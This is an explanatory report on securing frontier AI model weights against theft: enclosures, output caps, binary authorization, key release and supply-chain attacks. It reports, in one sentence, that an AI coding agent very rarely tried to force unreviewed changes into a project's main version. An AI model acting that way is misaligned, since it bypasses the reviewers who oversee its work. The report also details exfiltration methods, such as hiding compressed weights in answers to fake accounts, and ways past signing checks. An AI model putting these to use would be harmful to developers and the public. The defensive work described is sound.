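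Since 2025, academic teams have demonstrated attacks on the TEEs in widely used server processors. In several, researchers placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted traffic. Some attacks recovered the secret keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. These attacks require physical access to the machine, which manufacturers exclude from their security guarantees, so a software update is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

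Attacks that require inserting a device into a server are less of a threat to a developer with a guarded enclosure. An intruder who breaks in over the network can't insert the device, so the TEE can still stop someone who has taken over the operating system. The danger comes from technicians, corrupt guards and anyone who handles the hardware before it arrives.

Level 4 calls for four independent security layers. A developer can reasonably count a TEE and the guards as separate layers against a remote attacker, but should not count them as independent against someone already at the server, because a commercial TEE may fail soon after the guards do.

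Stolen attestation keys also create a danger outside the building. An attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its signing key at leisure, and use the key to make an unprotected machine look like a secure one. A system that sends weights to any machine with valid attestation would then send them to the attacker's machine. A developer can guard against this by keeping a list of the individual chips it has installed, alongside its inventory of copies, and sending weights only to those chips.

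### What level 5 adds, and what to decide early

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft is meant to defend against top-priority state operations. Its first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls, all adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures. It covers only the measures that developers must start years ahead, and a full level 5 system would need many more controls. The table compares the draft's physical measures with those of level 4.

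| | Level 4 (RAND) | Draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | A few defined connections, including those that serve customers | None, except encrypted links between the developer's own secure sites |
| Building | A separate room, away from thin shared walls and out of view | An unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and no windows unless safety codes require them |
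| Stray signals | Protection against the simplest attacks | Radio shielding, filtered power and shielded racks |
| Entry | Guards and electronic systems stop even a pair of people | Interlocking doors, and two fully vetted people present at all times |
| Traffic leaving the site | Encryption and a hardware cap | Two encryption devices from different suppliers, and alarmed conduit for traffic from machines with weights |
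| AI chips | A TEE that resists physical attack | The chip blocks the server by itself, encrypts its links to other chips and detects tampering |

The largest difference between a level 4 enclosure and the SL5 network is in their connections. The enclosure can answer the public's questions, while the network is for developing models and using them inside the company. The most valuable models are expected to spend much of their time on the developer's own research, so giving up public access would matter less. Within the network, the weights are kept in further enclosures.

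The racks also need much stronger shielding, which must weaken stray signals over a wide range of frequencies by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Some of the building rules come from the standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Not all of those rules are required, and which ones apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and the loss of research ideas.

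Several of these choices are hard to change later. A builder can add a guard post or glue a USB port shut in an existing data centre, but a continuous shielded shell has to be in the building's original design, because every power cable, cooling pipe and air duct passes through it. The paper also recommends that developers tell chip makers what security features they need while a chip is still being designed.

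The draft requires each enclosure for weights to fit in one facility and bars direct network links between enclosures. Any transfer above the output cap must go on encrypted physical media. A developer that plans to train one model across several data centres may find this impossible, and the draft lists the problem as an open question. If the rule stands, the developer will need a single site with enough electricity and space for the whole training run, and will have to secure it long before training starts.

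The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart argued in 2025 that level 5, unlike level 4 and below, would take coordination between industry and government. A developer building for level 4 does not need to pay for all of level 5 now, but it would be sensible to choose a site with room for the shell and the checkpoints, since a finished data centre cannot be moved.

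Official guidance still only describes the problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US standards agency NIST published in July, analyses the threats to purpose-built AI data centres and the gaps in their security. NIST took comments until late September. The Foundation for American Innovation advises developers to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until an AI-specific standard exists, and to document where AI chips and their networks need different controls.

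## Narrow, rate-limited interfaces to the weights

A protected enclosure still has connections to the outside, and an intruder could try to send the weights out through any of them. The developer can limit what each connection returns and how much data it carries. RAND introduces such limits at level 3 and calls for hardware to enforce them at level 4.

### Why nobody should read the file

Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, and so can an intruder who takes over their account. RAND therefore rules out direct read access at level 3, even for authorised staff. They have to work through software interfaces that make copying difficult, or in an isolated room that data cannot easily leave.

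Most work with a model does not require reading the weights file. Customers need only the model's answers. Researchers who fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, need to change the weights but rarely to look at them. Debugging and interpretability research are harder to accommodate because both involve examining the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. RAND warns that popular software for both gives full access to the weights, which breaks the level 3 rules. A developer would have to rewrite those tools or move the work into an isolated room.

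RAND suggests three interface designs: certified functions, arbitrary code with a limit on its output, and an isolated room. A security team may reject any of them or add its own, but every interface to every copy of the weights must follow an approved design.

### Certified functions

With certified functions, the server lets users do only a few things, and the security team has checked that none of them is easy to abuse. For the public service, the function accepts text and returns tokens. It may also return logits, the model's scores for each possible next token.

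Logits give an attacker more information than text does. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. One layer is a small part of a model, but the interface never returned any weights. At level 4, RAND recommends adding a little random noise to the logits. Attackers can also collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, though Brown and colleagues note that the imitation usually performs much worse than the original.

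Fine-tuning needs two more functions, which RAND would open only to trusted researchers. The first runs the model forwards, taking lists of numbers that represent the input and returning the results of the model's final layer. The second works backwards from gradients, which describe how the error would change if each result changed slightly, and returns the matching gradients for the input. The researcher can therefore measure the model's errors on another machine while the weights stay on the server.

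A function can look harmless because each call reveals almost nothing, but repeated calls can leak all the weights. Suppose a debugging function takes a position in the weight file and returns the single weight at that position. A short program could call it for every position in turn. A 1-terabyte file with 16 bits per weight contains 500 billion weights, so at a million calls a second the program would copy them all in under six days.

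Letting users choose the loss is just as dangerous. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are, and researchers often want to write their own formula for it. Ordinary formulas sometimes include the weights, for example to discourage very large ones. An attacker can write a formula that ignores the answers and equals the weight at position 1. The server then reports that weight as the "loss", and the attacker can repeat this for every other position to get the whole file.

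Reviewers have to consider what a function could reveal over billions of calls. RAND applies this test to its level 5 hardware, where fine-tuning must not expose the weights even over all the requests a device is likely to receive in its lifetime.

### Arbitrary code behind an output quota

Researchers often can't say in advance which functions they will need, so RAND suggests instead letting them run any code next to the weights and limiting how much data comes out. The server has one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that only returns results. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. That is 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a 1-terabyte file. It is also about 890 bits a second, although RAND gives "about 100", perhaps meaning bytes.

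The security team does not need to understand the code, because even malicious code cannot send more than the quota. The input connection could still leak information, because an ordinary network connection acknowledges the data it receives, and an attacker could hide information in those replies. A data diode, which physically passes data in only one direction, would prevent this.

RAND also gives a more generous example, in which up to 50 approved researchers may each take out 1 gigabyte a month. One account could take out 12 gigabytes a year, or 1.2 percent of a 1-terabyte file, and all 50 could take out 600 gigabytes, or 60 percent. To meet the 1 percent target, the 50 researchers would have to share 10 gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes each per month. That is plenty for text and charts but very little for recording a model's internal activity. The 1-gigabyte quota would still slow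 down one dishonest researcher, who would need more than 80 years to take the full file, but it offers much less protection against an intruder who controls many accounts or the system that assigns the quotas.

### An isolated room

An isolated room gives researchers the most freedom. They can run any code and see any amount of output. But the computers have no outside network connection and no working ports, and guards stop people from carrying electronic devices in or out. The design relies on people being able to take away very little in their heads or on paper. This is reasonable for weights, since 60 gigabytes printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill 20 million pages.

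RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to expand than the others. It also warns that guards may find it increasingly difficult to ensure nobody is carrying digital technology.

### What level 4 adds

At level 4, every connection between the enclosure and the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The hardware does little more than accept requests for answers and, if necessary, for training. RAND suggests a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer configures for one task. If the interface rarely changes, the developer can instead use a chip whose circuits the manufacturer has fixed permanently. Zero-days for ordinary operating systems would be of little use against either chip. But an FPGA can be reconfigured, so the developer also has to control who can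 do that.

Simple hardware is also easier to check mathematically. Such checks, called formal verification, include proving that a system cannot send out data without authorisation. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance.

Hardware must also cap the combined output of all the connections, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. This cap covers all traffic, including answers to the public. The 1 percent limit from level 3, which covers only some interfaces, continues to apply to them. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

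For a 1-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 12,700 bits a second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. Data centre cables carry millions of times as much, so the developer needs a deliberately slow line or a simple device that counts the data and stops the flow at the limit. The cap applies to continuous connections. A copy for a new data centre would take 20 years over such a line, so it has to travel another way, under the approval rules for copying.

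### How long a theft would take

A simple formula shows how much protection a cap gives:

theft time = effective size ÷ output rate

The effective size of the weights is the amount of data a thief needs for a useful copy. RAND advises developers to assume it is at most a tenth of the weights' size in memory, and preferably less. A thief who used both shortcuts RAND describes, storing only 4 bits per weight and taking only a quarter of the weights, would have a copy 16 times smaller than a 16-bit original.

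| Stolen copy of a 1 TB model | Data to move | Level 4 cap (50 GB a year) | RAND's 50-account quota (600 GB a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 20 years | 20 months |
| With RAND's tenfold discount | 100 GB | 2 years | 2 months |
| Compressed 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

These times assume that the intruder uses all of the permitted output, so legitimate traffic would slow the theft. The cap does not remove the intruder, so it only helps if the security team notices the theft before it is complete. However, 15 months is a long time compared with the six weeks or more that Microsoft needed to discover Midnight Blizzard.

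A developer can restore the 20-year figure by setting the annual cap at 5 percent of the effective size. With the tenfold discount, this is 5 gigabytes a year, which also cuts the output available to legitimate users to a tenth. Because the cap is a percentage, a larger model takes as long to steal as a smaller one, but its legitimate users can receive more data.

### Compressing the weights to steal them

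Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work quickly. A thief can accept a copy that works badly at first and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller such a copy could be. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared codebook, so the file stored only an entry number for each group. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To restore the model, they rebuilt the approximate weights and trained them further.

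The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The original scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight and training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, it scored 54.9 percent. AQLM, a leading conventional method, scored 23.5 percent at the same size, which is no better than guessing. Random weights that received the same training scored 25.6 percent, so the training alone does not explain the result. Brown and colleagues call the compression 16-fold, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, which would lengthen the theft in the table from 15 months to about 17.

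A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight. At 3 bits it scored 65.5 percent, and the new method had no advantage over AQLM. The repair training for Qwen2-7B used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as for the smaller model, and more training might have recovered some of the drop.

For Llama-3-70B, the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test whether the model still worked. The match remained close down to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold compression. If a frontier model still worked after that much compression, an attacker could shrink a 1-terabyte weight file to about 6 gigabytes and steal it under the level 4 cap in less than seven weeks.

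All three models are far smaller than a frontier model, so the evidence for 16-fold compression at frontier scale is thin. It is still sensible to plan for that figure, because RAND reached a similar one by a different method and a thief may accept a slightly damaged model. The calculation assumes that the weights start at 16 bits each. A file that already uses 8 bits per weight can be compressed only half as much, so a developer should base the calculation on the number of weights, not the file size.

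Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model's weights through a public service. In their scenario, the attacker has taken over the servers of a model like GPT-4 and hides the weights in answers to fake customers. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), up to 200,000 fake accounts and room for hidden data in up to a tenth of each answer. The table applies their formula to those upper limits, with and without the 32-fold compression they assumed for this estimate.

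| What the service sends to each user per day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The researchers assumed a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. With text alone, compression would then raise the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.25 percent to 83 percent. The estimate doesn't account for the fact that a busier attacker would be easier to spot, or that someone might notice the computing power used to compress the weights on the victim's own servers.

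Sending images, voice or video helps the attacker even more than compression does, because the service needs much more bandwidth. Brown and colleagues suggest sending the finished media to users from separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights can have a bandwidth limit suited to text.

### Changing the weights to make theft harder

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. In the first, they trained a small model to have fewer regularities for a compressor to exploit, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

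Another defence keeps rewriting the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. It uses two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, which a language model multiplies together when it works out which earlier words matter. The defender multiplies W_K by a third table, O, and changes W_Q in a way that cancels this out:

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

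The product stays the same however often O changes, so an attacker can use it to convert the stolen pieces into a common form. When the researchers did this for one layer of a small model, they needed only tens of training steps to get it working again. Rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder, so the defence may still slow an attacker down.

The researchers favoured the third defence, a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. That is far less than the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark could help a developer trace a leak if it gets hold of the stolen copy, but it may never do so if a state uses the model in secret.

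### Serving the public under a cap

At about 2 bytes per token, a cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough to answer 16 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that ChatGPT was producing about 100 billion words a day. That is around 1.5 million tokens a second, nearly 2,000 times the cap. A connection with that capacity could carry a 1-terabyte file in under four days, or a 16-fold compressed copy in under six hours. Splitting the traffic among ten data centres, each with its own cap, would make theft from any one of them ten times slower, which is still far too fast.

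Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed sharply about output caps. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not significantly limit legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that whether a cap is practical depends on what the enclosure is used for. Researchers can often manage with small outputs, so a strict cap is realistic for their machines, but a popular public service could not operate under a cap anywhere near RAND's example of 5 percent.

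A looser cap may still be useful. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting the total data that leaves the servers while still letting them answer customers. Compressing the answers would allow a lower limit. Even if the limit were too high to prevent theft, an attacker would need much of the bandwidth to finish quickly. Taking half of it at a busy time would leave many customers without answers, and they would soon complain. An attacker who took only 1 percent would attract less attention, but would need more than three weeks instead of six hours to extract the 16-fold compressed copy.

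An attacker could hide the weights in answers to fake accounts, whose users would not complain, so the developer also needs a way to check the answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* inspired later research on doing this through inference verification. A second machine, outside the intruder's control, reruns the model on a sample of the questions and compares the results with the tokens the first machine sent. If the intruder has replaced some tokens with stolen data, the two will differ.

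Models choose tokens partly at random, so the second machine has to use the same random numbers as the first. Differences in how chips do arithmetic can still change a token occasionally, and an attacker could hide a little data by making changes that look like these. But a theft requires so many answers that checking even a small sample should catch a careless attacker. A 500-token answer carries about 1 kilobyte, so a 16-fold compressed copy of the weights would take more than 60 million answers, even if they contained nothing else. Checking one answer in 10,000 would cover about 6,000 of them. The developer has to pay for the extra computing, and the second machine needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be protected by an enclosure.

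### What Anthropic reports using

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the environments that hold the company's weights. AI Safety Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's level 3. The company called the limits more experimental than its other new controls. To introduce them, staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed, and thought it might later need to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

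Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) put these limits first in its list of notable controls for protecting weights, but the company did not claim it could stop states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic has since revised that part of its reporting, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later edition. Anthropic does not disclose the rate at which data may leave, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

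In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow work, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic had also built a prototype of inference verification that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. During this work it began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype is good evidence that a large developer can run such checks on real traffic, but Anthropic's stated aim is to ensure nobody has tampered with the answers. To use the checks against theft, a developer would also need to measure how much hidden data could still get past them and use that figure as the output rate in the formula.

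## Allowing only approved code to read the weights

Computers cannot yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the program that answers users' questions has to decrypt them first. Anyone who can change that program can make it copy the weights. A few extra lines of code would be enough, and an intruder would not have to break the encryption or log in as someone with access to the file.

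Binary authorization protects the weights by letting machines run only programs built from reviewed and approved source code. A developer can also release the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine whose hardware has confirmed which program it is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (an AI security company) and Anthropic, sets out a design for this but does not describe what Anthropic itself runs.

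### From an edit to a signed program

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the checks on a code change, such as one that makes the serving program faster, before it runs in the company's data centres. A system called Borg starts and manages programs there. Google built the checks to protect users' data, but the same steps work for weights.

At least one other engineer and the owners of the affected system must approve the change before it enters the central code repository. They compare the new code with the old and judge whether the change does anything beyond its stated purpose. Changes to settings go through the same review, because an intruder could do as much harm by turning on detailed logging as by adding new code.

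RAND warns that a code review rule does little if staff can force a change through or edit the files directly. AI coding agents make this problem more pressing. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most users of its coding agent inside the company let it change code and run simple commands without approving each action. It also reported that its model had, very rarely, tried to force changes into the main version of a project. A code repository that enforces review will reject such changes whether a person or an AI submits them.

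A build service then turns the source code into a program. If engineers did this on their own laptops, nobody could be sure that the program matched the code the reviewers had read. Google's build service runs in a locked environment, separate from the staff who use it. For each program, it signs a record of origin that lists the source code, the other components, the build settings and the program's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file.

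An intruder who controlled the build service could sign a false record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. A second team can then build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. Every stage, including the final packaging, has to be reproducible, because even a timestamp in the file can make the hashes differ.

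### Starting the job

Each program at Google runs under a service identity, which is like a user account for software. Every identity has a policy that defines what code may use it and with what settings, and changing the policy requires a code review too. Before starting a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate, which it needs to prove its identity to other services. Otherwise the controller won't start the job, even if the employee who submitted it is generally allowed to start jobs.

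The check works at a very large scale. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week. It also explains that a policy can require separate signatures from the build service, the vulnerability scanner and the quality testers. An intruder who took over the scanner would still lack the other two signatures.

Companies outside the largest technology firms can also check that code is signed before it runs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, will run any image without checking who built or signed it. The payments company Block added a plug-in that checks signatures before launch, as its *Kube Policies BinauthZ Closing the Supply Chain Gap in Kubernetes* describes.

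Someone may still change a program after it starts. Google checks at least once a day that running jobs comply with current policy, and notifies the owners of any that do not. At level 3, RAND also calls for a "gold image", a read-only master copy of all software that affects the security of the weights. The security team frequently compares the hashes of the copies in use with those of the master, and has to correct any mismatch, whether it comes from an intrusion or a mistake. A state intruder who controls the operating system can defeat this check by making the system report the expected hash, so level 4 requires evidence from the hardware.

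### Releasing the key

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the machine holds only encrypted weights when it starts, and it obtains the key in four steps:

1. Each stage of start-up computes the hash of the next stage before running it. A security chip adds this to its record using the formula *new value = hash(old value, hash of next stage)*. A change to any stage therefore changes the final value, and later software cannot reverse it. This process is called measured boot.
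2. The program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a pair of keys for one use. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the public key.
3. A key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved programs.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the one-use public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it, so an intruder who copied the attestation would gain nothing.

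A hostile program can still start under measured boot, but its measurement will not match an approved one, so the key service will not send the key. The approved measurements must come from the signed builds; otherwise, the earlier reviews would not affect which program gets the weights.

The evidence usually has to cover the main processor as well as the AI chip. With NVIDIA's H100 chips, the program on the main processor launches the work and handles readable weights, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post by Stanford's Hazy Research group. The evidence doesn't need to cover the main processor if only the AI chip can decrypt the weights and the main processor just passes them along.

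*Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple applies the same principle from the user's side, on servers that run AI models for iPhones and other devices. Apple publishes the measurements of all the software on these servers in a log that it can add to but not secretly edit. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Someone who secretly signed a hostile version would have to list it publicly, or servers running it would receive no requests. Apple publishes the software itself up to 90 days after listing it, so outside researchers may find a problem only after the version has been in use.

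An AI developer could run a private log of this kind and have its key service reject any program not listed in it. An intruder could still release a hostile program, but could not remove the log's record of it unnoticed.

Products and designs for key release already exist. NVIDIA has published a design for models installed on customers' premises, in which a key-release service checks the hardware and software before the program can read the weights. The AI developer Cohere offers a service that runs models inside TEEs and uses Intel's attestation service to check the evidence, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. OpenAI has proposed that only authorised AI chips be able to decrypt weights, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

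Anthropic's February 2026 list of controls includes a rule that only approved software may run on employees' devices. This helps keep malware off laptops, but it does not determine which server program may read the weights.

### Ways past the checks

Google lets staff skip the launch check in an emergency so they can restore a failed service quickly. They have to give a reason, and the system records which code they launched and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. This is too weak for weights, though sensible for most services, because the unreviewed program may already be reading the weights when the notice arrives. A developer could keep the override for launching programs but have no override in the key service, and restore a failed model by returning to the last approved version. Apple went further and left remote logins and debugging tools off its servers, so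 its engineers cannot use them even during an outage.

Research code is harder to control. Researchers often write Python scripts, which run inside another program called an interpreter. They may also use notebooks, which run each piece of code as soon as the researcher enters it. A check on the program file covers only the interpreter, so approving a Python interpreter that can read the weights amounts to approving every script anyone might give it. Some older formats for weight files cause a similar problem, because a file can contain code that runs when a program opens it.

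For the public service, the developer can put every script inside the measured package and remove any means of loading more. Apple's servers enforce this with a signed list of permitted code that nobody can change while the server is running, and they block the creation of new code in memory. Much AI software compiles code for the chip as it runs, so a developer that adopted Apple's block on new code would have to rewrite some of that software. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict security review anyway, because they depend on so many other components.

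Google acknowledges that human review before launch does not suit machine learning code that changes from one experiment to the next. It uses other controls for this work but does not describe them. A rule allowing only approved code may therefore be hardest to apply to the people who work most closely with the weights. After a 2026 breach involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI reviewed research workloads one by one before letting them resume, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

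Debugging and interpretability tools belong in the isolated room or behind the output quota, not on the list of programs that can obtain the serving key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and interpretability research out of their design. They also warn about TEEs that can run in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program. A key service that releases the key to a TEE in that mode would probably also release it to a program outside any TEE.

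An approved program can also contain a flaw. Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether someone has since taken control of it. The program in the TEE has to read users' questions, weight files and replies from other services, and a mistake in handling any of these could let an intruder run code inside the TEE. An intruder who already controls the server around the TEE can send the program malformed replies. The best defence is a small program with few components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one well-designed loader can serve many different models, so it should rarely need to change, and reviewers can examine each version closely.

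Old versions of the code remain dangerous after the developer fixes their flaws, because their signatures are still valid. An intruder can start a version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Microsoft had a similar problem with its 2016 signing key. The key service should therefore accept only a short list of current measurements, not everything the developer has ever signed. If an intruder may have extracted the key from a flawed version, the developer also has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, though this does not protect a copy of the encrypted file that the intruder took earlier.

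The key service itself is an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Easy to set up, sometimes with built-in attestation checks | The provider, or an intruder with an administrator's account, could change who gets the key |
| The developer's own machine | A cloud administrator cannot change the rules | The developer has to build it securely and protect its connection to the TEE |
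| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected hardware | It is difficult to build, and some TEEs have nowhere to keep the key when they restart |

The first option can fail with a single edit to the list of permitted users. Someone who takes over the administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, add themselves to the list and decrypt the file without touching the serving program. RAND's requirement that the key stay inside the TEE effectively rules out the first two options at level 4. Wherever the service runs, the developer should record each use of the key. For especially dangerous models, the developer can also keep the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

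### Build, launch or key release

The developer can reject a bad program when it is built, when it starts or when it asks for the key. Problems caught at build time are the easiest to fix, but the build service has no information about where a program will run or what data it will read. Google therefore applies its policies at launch. Launch checks also matter because, as Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* points out, an insider could bypass the build process and launch a program directly.

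A launch check catches that insider, but it depends on the software that starts programs. A state that takes over this software with a zero-day can start any program. A check at key release still works in that case, because the hostile program gets only encrypted weights. Key release is therefore the best place for the final decision at level 4.

However, the key service only compares measurements and does not check whether the code is safe. Code with a malicious change that got through review would still have an approved measurement. The service also cannot take back a key once a program has it. A developer introducing these controls should start with trusted builds, as Lees and Chuvakin advise, because the later checks are only as good as the list of approved programs.

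### Testing that an unapproved program is refused

A reviewer can test the system with a file of random numbers in place of the weights, encrypted with its own key and covered by the same rules. The approved program should be able to decrypt it. This has to come first, because a key service that was simply broken would refuse everything and appear to pass. The reviewer then tries:

- an unsigned program
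- the approved program with one byte changed
- a program signed with a key that the policy does not trust
- the approved program with an unapproved setting
- an old version that the developer withdrew because of a flaw
- the approved program in debug mode
- an approved interpreter with a new script

The reviewer should try each one through the normal launch system, then start it directly on a server and request the key. The second test shows whether the key service still refuses when an intruder bypasses the launch check. Each refusal should also appear in the logs and alert the security team. The reviewer can then disconnect the service that checks the policies to confirm that no new programs launch while it is down.

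Google's tool has a dry-run mode that logs violations but lets the program run, so a log of violations does not prove that the system blocked anything. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google began in this mode and found that its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so it now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start. Google also allows approved exceptions, some of which turn the check off completely. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every service identity that can reach the weights or their key, and confirm that each has an enforced policy with no exceptions.

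## Securing the software and hardware supply chain

An approved program can still be malicious if one of its components came from a compromised supplier. Most of the code on a typical server comes from other companies and volunteers, and nearly all of the hardware comes from other companies.

States attack suppliers because one break-in can reach thousands of customers, including some with strong defences. The customers install the supplier's updates themselves, and the updates have a valid signature. A state can also compel a supplier by law, make a secret agreement with it or buy it. RAND gives the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. Owning it gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

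### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders entered its network in 2019. The US and British governments later identified them as the SVR, the Russian agency behind Midnight Blizzard. The intruders put a program on the machines that built Orion, and it worked in three steps:

1. It waited for the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, to start building Orion.
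2. It replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, or hidden way in.
3. When the build finished, it put the original file back.

SolarWinds signed the compromised build of its Orion software and began distributing it as a normal update in March 2020. Reviewers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers inserted their code during the build.

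The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks on each new machine and then reported basic details of the customer's network, which the intruders used to choose their targets. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an infected version. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In some of these networks they also forged login tokens. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

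Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. If he was right, the operation was closer to RAND's top-priority category than to the standard operations that level 4 has to stop.

### XZ Utils: a patient volunteer

The second case needed far fewer people. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. The next year, several accounts with almost no other history complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

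In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor in two parts. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, the packaged download that many Linux distributors use. On some systems, the remote login service SSH loads part of XZ, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in.

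Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the main stable ones.

Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the name Jia Tan. The patience of the attack suggests a state, but a few people working part-time could have carried it out, an effort well within the budget of a standard operation.

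### Two attacks that reached OpenAI

On 31 March 2026, attackers hijacked the account of a maintainer of Axios, a popular library for sending web requests, and published two infected versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated job that signs the company's Mac apps downloaded one of these versions. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The company blamed two settings. The job identified outside code by a label that the code's owner could point at new code, instead of by a fixed version. It also accepted new packages no matter how recently they were published.

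Six weeks later, another attack began at TanStack, which makes libraries for building websites. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the project behind a supply chain standard, explains how it worked:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions, although nobody had approved it.
2. The code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse.
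3. TanStack's real release job loaded the cache. The malicious code then took the job's publishing token from memory and used it to publish infected packages.

An attacker published 84 infected versions of 42 TanStack npm packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

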